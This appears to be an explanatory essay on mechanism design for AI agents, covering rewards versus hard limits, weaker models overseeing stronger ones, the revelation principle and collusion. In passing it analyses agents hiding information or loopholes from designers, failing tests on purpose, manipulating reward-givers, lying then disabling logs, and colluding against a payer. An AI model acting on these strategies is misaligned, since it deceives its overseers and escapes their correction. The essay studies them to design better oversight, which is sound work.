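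An incomplete mechanism may be acceptable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people sometimes leave contracts incomplete on purpose and renegotiate when they know more, and that designers can plan to revise rewards in the same way. This plan is reasonable while mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice, but it works poorly with a more capable agent that foresees the revision, because the agent may withhold the information that would prompt the designer to change its reward.

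## The case for combining incentives with hard limits

A designer can combine payoffs with prohibitions so that each handles some cases the other misses. The designer can forbid the few outcomes that are too harmful to allow and use payoffs to steer agents among the rest.

A permission set is a payoff rule that assigns minus infinity to every action outside the set. A designer who can set rewards without restriction can therefore achieve everything a permission set can, and usually more.

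Bergemann and colleagues use this fact in a way that favours hard limits. In their model, an agent reports its type, and the designer then recommends an action and sets rewards that depend on the report. The agent may both lie about its type and ignore the recommendation. Suppose a maintenance agent reports a minor fault, for which the designer would always recommend replacing a part. If the designer forbids shutting down the plant after such a report, an honest agent is unaffected, while an agent that would have lied in order to shut down the plant no longer has a reason to. In the model, banning every action that the designer would never recommend after a given report therefore does no harm and sometimes helps. In practice, though, a designer may ban the best response to a fault that nobody foresaw.

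This explains why a designer might add limits to rewards, but not why anyone would use limits alone. One reason to do so is that whoever sets the rewards may have their own aims.

### An overseer with a bias of its own

People can't check everything a capable AI system does, so some developers have a weaker but more trusted model supervise a stronger one. Bergemann and colleagues ask how much power the weaker model should have. Their abstract example can be illustrated with an agent that buys wheat for a mill. The right amount each week is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 tonne, and only the agent learns what it is. An unbiased agent buys that amount, while a biased one aims for 0.3 tonnes more. The weaker model, as overseer, can tell how biased the agent is, perhaps by reading its written reasoning, but is itself biased towards buying 0.1 tonnes too much. The mill's human owner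 loses the square of the error, so overbuying by 0.3 tonnes means a loss of 0.09.

Suppose the overseer can only approve or reject. If it approves, the agent buys what it likes. If it rejects, the mill gets a fixed half tonne, and the owner loses 0.083 on average. The overseer approves the unbiased agent, and the owner loses nothing. It also approves the biased agent, whose purchases are only 0.2 tonnes above what the overseer wants, and the owner loses 0.09, slightly more than with the half tonne.

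Now suppose the overseer can choose a permission set, the range of amounts the agent may buy. The overseer caps the biased agent at 0.9 tonnes, which cuts the owner's loss from 0.09 to about 0.063. But the overseer also wants more wheat than the unbiased agent would order, so it makes that agent buy at least 0.2 tonnes. This raises the owner's loss with that agent by about 0.0027.

An overseer that can set any reward gets exactly what it wants. With a charge of 0.4 per tonne, the biased agent still overbuys by 0.1, and a bonus of 0.2 per tonne makes the unbiased agent overbuy by the same amount. The owner loses 0.01 in both cases.

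Let p be the probability that the agent is biased. The owner's expected loss is 0.09p under approval and 0.01 under rewards. Under permission sets it is

$$0.0027(1-p) + 0.0633p \approx 0.0027 + 0.0607p$$

| Chance that the agent is biased | Approval | Permission sets | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0045 | 0.0057 | 0.0100 |
| 0.10 | 0.0090 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 0.0180 | 0.0148 | 0.0100 |

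Approval is best when p is below 1/11, or about 0.09. Permission sets are best from there up to 11/91, or about 0.12, and rewards are best above that. When the agent is probably unbiased, the main danger is that the overseer will interfere, so the overseer should have little power. When the agent is more likely to be biased, it's worth accepting the overseer's small bias to correct the agent's large bias.

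The best method also depends on the overseer's own bias. If p stays at 0.05, rewards are best when the overseer wants 0.05 tonnes too many, permission sets when it wants 0.07 and approval when it wants 0.1. But by the overseer's own measure, rewards are always best, because they let it remove every departure from what it wants. An overseer may therefore report excellent results only because the agent now shares its bias.

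Permission sets are the best option only in a narrow range here, and at p = 0.10 they outperform approval by 0.0003. The example proves that a narrower tool can be better, but it isn't evidence that one usually is.

### A menu that keeps the overseer honest

The owner can do better still by writing a menu of reward rules and letting the overseer choose only from that menu. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a well-designed menu leads the agent to buy the right amount every week, even though the owner doesn't know which way the overseer is biased.

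Each rule on the menu is meant for one possible bias of the agent. The rule for a bias of 0.3 charges 0.6 per tonne on purchases of up to 1 tonne, which exactly cancels that bias. It forbids all other actions except two absurd ones, for instance buying 1.6 tonnes and selling 0.6 tonnes.

The absurd actions deter the overseer from choosing the wrong rule. Suppose the agent's bias could be anything from 0 to 0.3. If it is 0.3, the overseer might be tempted to choose the rule for 0.2, so that the agent overbuys by the 0.1 tonnes that the overseer wants. But the owner has set the rewards so that an agent with some bias left over will buy 1.6 tonnes whenever it would otherwise want more than 1, which happens in one week in ten. The overseer's expected loss then rises to about 0.030, compared with only 0.01 under the correct rule. Similarly, the option of selling 0.6 tonnes deters the overseer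 from exaggerating the agent's bias.

Combining graded charges with outright bans produces the ideal result, but only under strong assumptions. The owner has to know an upper limit on the overseer's bias, here 0.1, and how the payoffs of both the agent and the overseer fall as the error grows. The overseer has to read the agent's bias exactly. If it mistakes a bias of 0.3 for one of 0.2, the agent buys 1.6 tonnes in one week in ten even though nobody lied. The owner's expected loss is then about 0.051, compared with 0.04 if an overseer with a free choice of rewards made the same mistake. A mill can survive buying too much wheat, but few designers would want to make a dangerous action attractive to a strong agent just to keep its overseer honest.

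### When a limit beats a price

A designer who sets every reward may still prefer a limit, because it is hard to know how agents will respond to an incentive. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked whether a regulator should control pollution with a tax or an emission standard. The choice matters only when the regulator is uncertain about the costs or benefits, because a regulator who knew them all could match the result of any standard with a tax.

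Suppose a regulator wants a factory to remove some of its pollution. The best estimate is that it should remove 10 tonnes, at which point removing another tonne would cost 100 and bring benefits worth 100. Each tonne removed makes the next one cost 10 more. But the actual cost per tonne could be 20 higher or 20 lower than estimated, with equal probability. If the regulator orders the factory to remove 10 tonnes, it removes 10 in either case. If the regulator instead pays 100 per tonne, the factory removes 8 tonnes when costs are high and 12 when they are low.

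That flexibility is useful if the benefit of another tonne falls slowly, say by 2 per tonne. Society then saves money by cleaning up less when it is expensive and more when it is cheap, and the price does better than the order by 16. But suppose the benefit falls by 50 per tonne, because 10 tonnes is roughly what makes a river fit for swimming. Removing only 8 tonnes then does serious harm, removing 12 is largely wasted effort, and the price does worse than the order by 80. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the price is

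$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{2C''^2}\,(B'' + C'')$$

where σ² is the average squared error in the cost estimate (400 here), C″ is the rate at which the cost of another tonne rises (10), and B″ is the rate at which its benefit changes (−2 or −50). A limit is better whenever the benefit changes faster than the cost. Greater uncertainty about costs widens the gap between the two tools but doesn't change which one wins.

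Weitzman's extreme example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering each airline to supply some of them is wasteful, because some airlines could fly much more cheaply than others, but it is better than offering a price and getting too few planes. He thought that prices could fail disastrously in more situations than quotas could, so cautious planners would often choose quotas.

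A designer of AI agents is in the regulator's position because the designer cannot observe an agent's type, which includes what the agent gives up by holding back. The fee for near-duplicate database entries can be somewhat wrong without doing much harm, since each extra duplicate does about as much harm as the one before. But if the designer sets a fee for deleting backups and underestimates what an agent stands to gain by deleting the last copy, the agent will pay the fee, and nobody will be able to restore the data.

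Limits can also be easier to check. Weitzman gives the example of pollution that seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine. Inspectors can hardly measure this pollution, so a charge per unit won't work, but they can easily see whether the mine has installed the required equipment.

But a large and varied population makes prices more attractive. With a single price, the producers who can cut pollution cheaply do most of the cutting, whereas a regulator who gives each producer a quota has to guess which producers those are. Weitzman shows that this advantage grows with the number of producers whose costs vary independently. The advantage would be smaller for a thousand copies of the same model, because their costs probably rise and fall together.

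He compared only pure prices with pure quotas, mainly because they are simple and common, and saw no reason in principle to exclude mixtures. In the factory example, suppose the regulator pays 100 per tonne but requires the factory to remove between 9.5 and 10.5 tonnes. The table gives the gain from this mixture compared with an order to remove exactly 10 tonnes.

| Rule | Benefit falls by 2 per tonne | Benefit falls by 50 per tonne |
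|---|---|---|
| Order of 10 tonnes | 0 | 0 |
| Price of 100 | 16 | −80 |
| Price of 100, between 9.5 and 10.5 tonnes | 8.5 | 2.5 |

A regulator who doesn't know how fast the benefit falls can choose the mixture and do better than with the order in both cases. The limits need to be tight, though. If the regulator allowed anything from 9 to 11 tonnes, the mixture would lose 10 when the benefit falls quickly.

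### A fine that undid an unwritten limit

Weitzman's comparison assumes that producers treat a payment only as a cost or a gain. People sometimes read more into it, and a fine can then weaken a limit that was already working.

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and the contract did not specify what would happen if parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Then six centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of ten minutes or more, while the other four made no change. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation. The table shows the average number of late pick-ups per centre per week.

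| Centres | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled in the centres with the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. One is that parents had been careful because they didn't know whether the owner would refuse to keep their child if they came late too often. When she only charged 10 shekels, they concluded that nothing worse would happen, and removing the fine gave them no reason to think otherwise.

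The other explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's staying late as a favour they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. The price was low, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. This explains why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed only if people go on treating something as a commodity once it has had a price. The data aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

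If parents had been afraid of losing their child's place, the fine replaced a vague hard limit with a low, definite price. The obvious remedy is to state the limit along with the price. A centre could, for instance, charge for the first two late pick-ups in a month and withdraw the place after the third. Gneezy and Rustichini did not test such a rule, but they accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. They note that many American centres charge much larger fines, proportional to the delay, and seem to have few late parents.

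The result is famous, but it comes from ten centres in one part of one city. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) found the opposite in an online survey about a hypothetical day-care centre. Fines reduced the lateness that respondents expected of themselves, and expected lateness returned to its original level when the fines ended. There was very little sign that fines had displaced social motives. Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge that a survey is not a field experiment. People may also predict their own behaviour badly, so the survey weakens the original finding without overturning it.

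The explanation based on what parents learned about the owner carries over to AI agents fairly easily, because an agent that doesn't know how its operator will react to misconduct can learn from a small fine that the operator is lenient. The explanation based on favours applies only to agents that were already somewhat reluctant to exploit people.

### Learning what the limits have in common

Hard limits would cover much more if agents extended them to cases that the wording missed. For example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and gets a new ban each time. If the robot learned from the list instead of just obeying each entry, it could infer that it shouldn't break any vases. Even the first ban requires some learning, because the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light. A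 more ambitious hope is that enough varied examples would let an agent infer a rule unlike any of them, such as one against imprisoning small children.

There is some reason for optimism, because learning systems often generalise well to examples they haven't seen, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But the simplest lesson can be wrong. If people reward and penalise the robot by pressing buttons, the simplest explanation of its experience is that the buttons matter. A robot that concludes this has a reason to manipulate whoever presses them.

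An agent can also understand a prohibition perfectly without sharing its purpose. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame around 1980. It found that damaged warships could swap places with fuel ships at the rear, and the organisers changed the rules to slow such swaps down. The changes opened more loopholes than they closed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility. This loophole would have been just as useful to Eurisko if it had known exactly what the organisers disliked about the swaps, because its goal was to win. Learning from prohibitions ends the cycle of patches and new loopholes only if it changes the agent's goal.

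### Agents that give weight to one another

Some researchers would change the agents' aims directly. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that in some situations no realistic set of rules can lead self-interested agents to the best result, but agents that care about one another can reach it. In their example, two firms' AI agents develop software together. A contract can forbid either agent to abandon the project, which rules out the worst outcome. But it can't require hard work, because neither firm can observe how much effort the other's agent makes.

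Say that working hard costs an agent 1 and is worth 3 to the other. If both work hard, each gains 2, yet each would gain even more by slacking while the other worked. Huang and colleagues call an agent *prosocial* if it maximises

$$V_i = u_i + \lambda W$$

where u_i is its own payoff, W is the total payoff of all the agents and λ is the weight it gives to that total. Working hard lowers u_i by 1 and raises W by 2, so an agent will work hard if λ is greater than one half. The contract deals with abandonment, and the agents' own preferences do what it can't.

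The theorem requires that agents face a social dilemma, in which cooperation raises the total payoff but an agent can sometimes gain by defecting. The rules must also be unable to distinguish between situations that call for different actions. Finally, whatever rules the designer picks, there must be some chance of a situation in which the best joint action is not an equilibrium among self-interested agents. Given this last condition, the proof that self-interested agents fall short on average takes only a few lines, so the argument depends mostly on how often the condition holds. Huang and colleagues think it holds widely, because real contracts can't anticipate everything. They accept that it fails when a contract can cover every relevant situation, or when the designer can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. In their simulations of language-model agents sharing a resource,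 prosocial agents did better than selfish ones under every type of contract.

In the proof, every agent also has the same λ, which must be large enough. In a mixed population, a selfish agent can exploit a prosocial one by slacking while it works. Huang and colleagues therefore call for ways to certify how cooperative an agent is. That could be difficult, since a selfish agent would have good reason to pretend to be prosocial.

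How prosocial agents behave also depends on whose payoffs W includes. Two software developers would finish their project, but if W covers two rival sellers and not their customers, the best joint action is to keep prices high. Sellers that gave enough weight to each other's profits would keep prices high without any agreement, and deterring them would take stronger measures than deterring selfish sellers. To prevent this, the designer would have to count the customers' losses in W or keep an enforced rule against collusion.

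## Does the revelation principle apply to AI agents?

A designer who wants to change payoffs has an enormous number of rules to choose from. Even a simple auction could have sealed or open bids, one round or fifty, an entry fee, or a form on which bidders explain their plans. The revelation principle narrows the search to incentive-compatible mechanisms, which give participants no reason to lie, because these can achieve whatever any other mechanism achieves in equilibrium.

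Allan Gibbard proved a version of the revelation principle in 1973 for strategies that are best whatever the other agents do. In the late 1970s, several economists independently extended it to equilibrium, including Roger Myerson in 1979. Myerson's *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* (1982) extended it to agents that act as well as report. *Roadmap on Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment and Governance in Sociotechnical Systems* (2024) proposes combining the principle with an automated search for mechanisms, in which training rewards social value and penalises departures from incentive compatibility. Such a penalty can leave small gains from lying, which an optimising agent may find.

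### Letting the mechanism do the shading

Suppose each agent i has a type θ_i and sends a message, and a rule g turns all the messages into an outcome. In equilibrium, agent i follows a strategy s_i, which fixes the message it sends for each type it might have. The revelation principle states that the designer can replace g with a rule h that asks only for types, makes honest reporting an equilibrium and produces the same outcome for every combination of types. The new rule is

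$$h(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n) = g\big(s_1(\theta_1),\dots,s_n(\theta_n)\big)$$

The new mechanism collects each agent's reported type, computes the message that agent would have sent under the old rules, and applies the old rules to those messages.

The sale of Erika's piano to Peter shows why honesty is then an equilibrium. As before, each person's value for the piano is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and they trade at the midpoint of their prices if Peter's is higher. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) describes an equilibrium in which Erika asks for two thirds of her value plus 1/4, and Peter offers two thirds of his plus 1/12. If Erika values the piano at 0.3, she asks for 0.45 and gains 0.101 on average.

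Now a mediator asks both for their values in confidence, works out these two prices and applies the midpoint rule. Erika reports 0.3, and the mediator asks for 0.45 on her behalf. If she inflates her report to 0.45, the mediator adds a margin to that figure too and asks for 0.55, and her average gain falls to 0.090. She could have asked for 0.55 in the old game, where it would also have lowered her average gain.

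The general proof works the same way. If an agent of type θ_i claims to be type θ_i′, the mechanism sends s_i(θ_i′) on its behalf. The agent could have sent that message under the old rules, and the others' messages are the same as before. Since s_i(θ_i) was its best response then, it gains nothing by lying now.

The new mechanism produces the same results as the old one. Erika still keeps the piano when Peter values it only slightly more than she does, because the mediator now does the shading she used to do herself. So honest reporting in this sense is not evidence that the agents have better aims or that the outcome has improved.

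### Outcomes that no mechanism can reach

The proof of the revelation principle starts with a mechanism that already reaches an outcome and converts it into an honest mechanism that reaches the same outcome. The principle therefore doesn't guarantee that a designer can always find payoffs that make the wanted behaviour a best response, although people sometimes read it that way. Economists often use it to prove that no mechanism can reach a given outcome, by showing that no honest mechanism can.

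Voting is the classic case. Suppose nine voters choose among plans A, B and C, and the plan with the most votes wins. Four prefer A, then B, then C. Three prefer B, then A, then C. Two prefer C, then B, then A. If everyone votes honestly, A wins with four votes. The two supporters of C do better by voting for B, which then wins by five votes to four. Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that changing how votes are counted can't solve this problem. If a voting rule doesn't use chance, can select any of three or more outcomes, and has to work for every possible ranking, it is strategy-proof only when one voter decides alone.

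A designer can avoid this result if it knows something about what the voters want. Suppose agents are choosing a temperature for a shared server room, and each prefers temperatures closer to its own ideal. The designer can then safely pick the median of the reported ideals. If an agent's ideal is below the median, reporting an even lower one changes nothing, and reporting a higher one can only leave the median where it is or move it further from what the agent wants. The second-price auction also avoids the result by restricting preferences, since it assumes that each bidder cares only about the item and the price. A designer who doesn't know what its AI agents want has less reason to rely on such assumptions.

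Erika and Peter can't secure every worthwhile trade either, but for a different reason. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that if no outsider contributes money, honest reporting and voluntary participation together require

$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \left(v_P - v_E - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) p(v_E, v_P)\, dv_E\, dv_P \ge 0$$

where v_E is Erika's value, v_P is Peter's, and p is the probability that they trade. Across the trades that take place, then, Peter's value must exceed Erika's by at least 1/2 on average. If they traded whenever Peter's value was higher, the average gap would be only 1/3. The least costly way to raise it is to give up the trades with the smallest gaps, and the average reaches 1/2 once they give up every trade with a gap below 1/4.

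They have to give up these trades because the gains from trade must cover the reward that each of them needs to be honest. Erika must earn at least as much by admitting that she would sell cheaply as by pretending that she wouldn't, and the same goes for Peter admitting that he would pay a lot. Trading whenever it helped would be worth 1/6 on average. The best mechanism is worth 9/64, or about 84 per cent of that. It misses 7 of every 16 worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the least to gain.

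A subsidy can restore the missing trades. Suppose Erika and Peter report their values and trade whenever Peter's is higher. Peter pays the value Erika reported, Erika receives the value Peter reported, and an outsider pays the difference. If Erika's value is 0.3 and Peter's is 0.9, Peter pays 0.3, Erika receives 0.9 and the outsider pays 0.6. Neither can change their own price by lying, so honesty is best for both, as in the second-price auction. The outsider pays 1/6 on average, which equals the average gain from trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy is enough.

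AI agents that trade with their owners' money face the same limit as Erika and Peter. A developer who sets rewards in training has more freedom because, as Bergemann and colleagues point out, raising an AI agent's reward doesn't have to cost money.

The impossibility result also has exceptions. Suppose the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3. At a fixed price of 2, every worthwhile trade happens and nobody gains by lying. The original proof also assumes that traders value money in direct proportion to its amount. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that without this assumption, efficient trade is possible when the traders dislike risk enough.

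### A second equilibrium in which both lie

The subsidy scheme makes honesty best for each trader whatever the other does, yet it has another equilibrium. Suppose Erika always reports 0 and Peter always reports 1. They always trade, Peter pays nothing and Erika receives 1. Neither can gain by changing their own report, because it affects only what the other pays or receives. Each gains 1/2 on average, compared with 1/6 when both are honest. The outsider's average bill rises from 1/6 to 1, and the piano changes hands even when it is worth more to Erika.

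A mechanism *partially implements* an outcome if at least one of its equilibria produces that outcome, and *fully implements* it if every equilibrium does. The revelation principle guarantees only partial implementation. When a designer replaces a mechanism with its honest equivalent, the old outcome is still an equilibrium, but the replacement may introduce new, unwanted equilibria.

Full implementation is much harder. Eric Maskin showed in 1977 that, when agents know one another's preferences, a designer can achieve it only if the designer's goals satisfy a condition called monotonicity. Suppose the designer wants outcome A in one situation. If A hasn't fallen below any alternative in any agent's ranking in a second situation, the designer must want A there too. If the goals fail this condition, every set of rules allows a bad equilibrium.

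In a single encounter, the equilibrium in which Erika and Peter both lie is fragile. If the piano is worth 0.4 to Peter and he suspects that Erika may honestly report 0.7, reporting 1 could make him pay more than 0.4. Agents that meet repeatedly have more reason to settle on lying, because both do better that way than by reporting honestly. This would be tacit collusion against whoever pays the subsidy.

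### Side agreements and leaked reports

Erika and Peter could also make an explicit deal. Even in an equilibrium, two agents may be able to gain by changing their behaviour together, and the subsidy scheme makes such a deal easy because it pays for both lies.

In 1997, Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort studied collusion, assuming that the colluding agents have secrets from one another as well as from the designer. An agent that wants a larger share of the proceeds may lie to its partners, so a side contract has to give its members a reason to be honest. The designer can then look for mechanisms in which no workable side contract benefits the agents. This may be less effective against copies of the same AI model, which could have few secrets from one another and therefore agree more easily.

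Even without an agreement, agents can upset a mechanism if one learns what another has reported. In *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) gives an example in which an object is worth 0 or 80 to the seller and 20 or 100 to the buyer, with equal probability. A mediator arranges a trade at 50 when the seller's value is 0 and the buyer's is 100. The price is 80 when the values are 80 and 100, and 20 when they are 0 and 20, but in both cases the mediator lets the trade go ahead only five times in six.

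A seller with a value of 0 who knows nothing about the buyer's report expects to earn 33.33 by reporting honestly and the same by claiming a value of 80, so honesty is an equilibrium. If the seller first learns that the buyer reported 100, the seller earns 50 by reporting honestly and 66.67 on average by claiming 80. A designer who relies on a mechanism like this for AI agents must therefore stop the agents from reading one another's messages, which may be hard if they share a workspace.

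### A designer that uses what it learns

Honesty is also risky for an agent if the designer can use its report against it. Suppose a designer needs a job done this month and next month, and the job is worth 20 each time. The agent's cost of doing it is either 2 or 6, with equal probability. If the designer can commit to paying 6 in both months whatever the agent reports, the agent has no reason to lie.

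Without that commitment, a designer who learns that an agent's cost is 2 will offer only 2 next month. An agent with a cost of 2 then earns 4 this month and nothing next month if it is honest, but 4 in each month if it claims a cost of 6. The designer could raise this month's pay to 10 for an agent that reports a cost of 2, so that honesty earns as much as lying. But an agent with a cost of 6 would then claim a cost of 2, collect 10, and turn down next month's offer. No system of payments makes both kinds of agent honest and gets the job done in both months.

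The designer can still get the work done by not asking the agent its cost. It pays 6 this month and learns nothing about that cost. Next month, an offer of 6 leaves the designer with 14 for certain, while an offer of 2 leaves it with 18 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 9, so it offers 6 again. A mechanism without reports has reached an outcome that honest reporting can't, so the revelation principle fails.

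Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, found that part of the principle still holds for a single agent when the designer cannot fully commit. The designer can still ask for the agent's type, and honesty can still be one of the agent's best strategies, but the agent may have to lie some of the time. Because these lies keep the designer uncertain, the designer cannot fully exploit the agent when it is honest.

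Doval and Skreta (2021), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, restore honest reporting by limiting what the designer learns. The agent reports its type privately to the mechanism, which gives the designer only a belief, meaning a probability for each possible type. In the example above, the agent could safely admit to a cost of 2 if the designer learned only that both costs were still equally likely. Similarly, an outside evaluator could tell an AI developer whether a model passed a test without sharing the model's answers, as long as the developer could not get them another way.

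The revelation principle applies less widely when there are several agents. Bester and Strausz indicated in the working-paper version of *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* that their result doesn't extend to this case. Evans and Reiche (2008), in *Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle*, showed that it does if the designer can use payments, unless two or more of the agents have private information. In a population of AI agents, more than two usually will, so the result usually won't extend to them.

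Commitment is especially doubtful in the patch cycle, because a designer who adds a rule after each surprise uses what it learns to change the agents' payoffs. An agent that expects this has a reason to hide a loophole, even if it would have reported the loophole to a designer who had promised not to change its payoffs.

### Claims that only some agents can make

The proof also assumes that an agent can send any message that the type it imitates could have sent. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1986 that the revelation principle can fail without this assumption. Suppose agents with true test scores of 50, 60 and 70 can each inflate their score by up to 10 points, to a maximum of 70. All of them want access to a tool, but the designer wants to give it only to the agents with true scores of 60 and 70.

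If the designer admits everyone who reports at least 60, the agent with 50 inflates its score and gets in. If the designer admits only those who report 70, the agent with 60 inflates its score and gets in, but the agent with 50 can't. The second rule produces the outcome the designer wants, but only because the agent with 60 lies. No mechanism in which every agent reports honestly can produce that outcome, because any rule that admits the agent with 60 when it reports its true score also admits the agent with 50 when it claims to have 60.

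The problem arises because the agent with 50 can pass for 60, and the agent with 60 can pass for 70, but the agent with 50 can't pass for 70. Green and Laffont showed that the principle holds when any type that can pass for a second type can also pass for every type the second can pass for.

Bergemann and colleagues build this condition into their model of AI agents. A more capable agent can pretend to be less capable by failing tests on purpose, but a weak agent can't pass tests beyond its ability. If a strong agent can imitate a middling one, and a middling one can imitate a weak one, then the strong agent can imitate the weak one. This assumption is reasonable when an agent can fail as many questions as it likes. It wouldn't hold if evaluators overlooked a small drop in performance but noticed a large one, because an agent could then lower its score by 10 points without being caught, but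 not by 20.

The principle also ignores the effort of sending messages, and a full type can be very long. When several AI agents interact, Bergemann and colleagues include in each agent's type its beliefs about the other agents, its beliefs about their beliefs, and so on. No real agent would write all that down, so the researchers interpret a "report" broadly, as anything the designer can observe before deciding how to treat the agent, such as a test score, a request to use a tool or a record of past work. These reports can take time and computing power to produce. A mechanism that needs only a short message may therefore be practical even when the equivalent mechanism, in which agents honestly report their full types, is not.

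### More than one designer

An AI agent may answer to a developer who sets its rewards, a customer who sets its permissions and a marketplace that sets its fees. The revelation principle as stated above assumes a single designer. When there are several, each designer would also like to learn what the agent knows about the others' offers.

Suppose two platforms rent out computing power at 10 an hour. The first promises to match any lower price that a customer finds at the second. If the second platform cuts its price to 9, it attracts few new customers, because they can get the same price without switching. It has little reason to cut, so both platforms can keep charging 10. In the usual direct mechanism, the first platform would ask customers only how much they value computing power. It couldn't respond to its rival's price, so the mechanism can't reproduce this outcome.

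Larry Epstein and Michael Peters proved in 1999 that a revelation principle still holds among competing designers if agents report what the other designers offer as well as their own preferences. But one designer's offer may depend on another's, which may depend on the first in turn. Epstein and Peters constructed a set of messages that can describe these interdependent offers, but it is far more complicated than a list of values or costs. A marketplace designer who considers only mechanisms that ask AI agents about their own types may therefore miss useful ones.

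### Agents that learn and owners who mislead them

A mechanism designed for honest reports reproduces the old outcome only if agents stop making the strategic adjustments that it now makes for them. Suppose an AI agent has learned from ordinary auctions to bid half its value. The seller introduces a mechanism that halves declared values automatically, but the agent still halves its value out of habit. If the item is worth 10, the agent declares 5 and the mechanism bids 2.5 instead of 5. Vincent Crawford has reconsidered Myerson and Satterthwaite's bargaining problem without assuming that traders will play the designer's intended equilibrium.

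Learning can correct a habit like this, but it can also give an owner a reason to misinform the agent acting for them, even though the agent is trying to help. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies software agents that minimise regret, which means that in the long run they do about as well as if they had always taken whichever single action turned out best. The owner gives the agent some facts, such as a firm's production costs, and the agent learns how to act against other agents.

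In one of their examples, two firms choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs either firm 1/2. Kolumbus and Nisan work out where the agents end up for different costs that the owners report to them:

| Costs reported to the agents | Output of each firm | Market price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2, both true | 1/6 and 1/6 | 0.667 | 0.028 and 0.028 |
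| 3/8 and 1/2, first owner lies | 1/4 and 1/8 | 0.625 | 0.031 and 0.016 |
| 2/5 and 2/5, both lie | 1/5 and 1/5 | 0.600 | 0.020 and 0.020 |

When the first owner understates its cost, its agent produces more than it should. The other firm's agent responds by cutting its output, which helps the first owner more than the overproduction hurts it. The second owner has the same incentive to understate its cost, so in the equilibrium between the owners, both report 2/5 and both earn less than if they had told the truth. Their customers benefit from the lower price, so misinformation doesn't always harm the people a designer wants to protect.

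Kolumbus and Nisan also report that the usual advice about auctions reverses when regret-minimising agents bid repeatedly. Owners do best by telling their agents the truth in a first-price auction, whereas they can gain by lying in a second-price auction. The usual proof that honest bidding is best in a second-price auction holds the rivals' bids fixed, but when the agents are learning, what an owner tells its own agent also affects what the rival agents learn to bid.

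These are mathematical results about particular learning algorithms, and language-model agents may behave differently. The results don't contradict the revelation principle, but they show that the designer has to apply it to the owners. In the example of the two firms, a platform that ran both agents could ask the owners for their true costs and pass on 2/5 to the agents itself. The owners would then have no reason to lie, although they would still earn only 0.020 each. A designer who analyses only the auction and treats each agent's instructions as its true type ignores the owners' choices.

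### Honesty and obedience

AI agents can lie to the designer or ignore its recommendations, and Myerson's version of the revelation principle covers both. As lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain, the designer controls some parts of the outcome and suggests actions for the parts the agents control. In equilibrium, the agents report truthfully and follow the suggestions, which Myerson called truth-telling and obedience.

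A designer has to test honesty and obedience together. Suppose a coding agent reports whether a fault lies in its code or in the server. If it blames the code, the designer recommends editing the code. If it blames the server, the designer gives it administrator rights and recommends a restart. But an agent with those rights could also switch off the logs that record its work. Say that the fault is actually in the code and that the agent's payoffs, including rewards, are as follows:

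| Report | Follows the recommendation | Takes its best other action |
|---|---|---|
| The code is at fault (true) | 5 | 2 |
| The server is at fault (false) | 4 | 8 |

An agent that lies and then disobeys gets 8, although it would lose by only lying or only disobeying. A designer who checked each deviation separately would wrongly conclude that the mechanism worked. Bergemann and colleagues call the combination a double deviation, and their definition of incentive compatibility requires that honesty followed by obedience beat every false report combined with the best action available after it.

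Their revelation principle for AI agents follows much the same steps as the piano example. The agent reports its type. The mechanism works out what message that type would have sent under the old rules and what reply it would have received, then recommends what that type would have done next. The rewards for each action stay the same. Because the agent may learn something between reporting and acting, the recommendation is a plan, such as "restart the server if memory is full, and otherwise call an engineer". Any combination of a false report and a disobedient action was already possible under the old rules and gained the agent nothing, so it gains nothing now. Bergemann and colleagues prove the result for one agent and for many.

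Under the revelation principle, a designer needs to consider only mechanisms in which agents report honestly and follow recommendations, as long as the assumptions about commitment and false claims hold. The principle applies even when an agent's aims differ from the designer's, because the agent follows the recommendations only when they serve its own aims.

Bergemann and colleagues require only that the wanted behaviour be an equilibrium, so agents could still settle on a different equilibrium that suits them better. Full implementation, in which every equilibrium produces the wanted behaviour, could help to deter collusion, but they leave it to future work. Their model also assumes a single round of communication and a designer who keeps to the announced rewards, whereas a real designer might revise the mechanism after seeing what the agents do.

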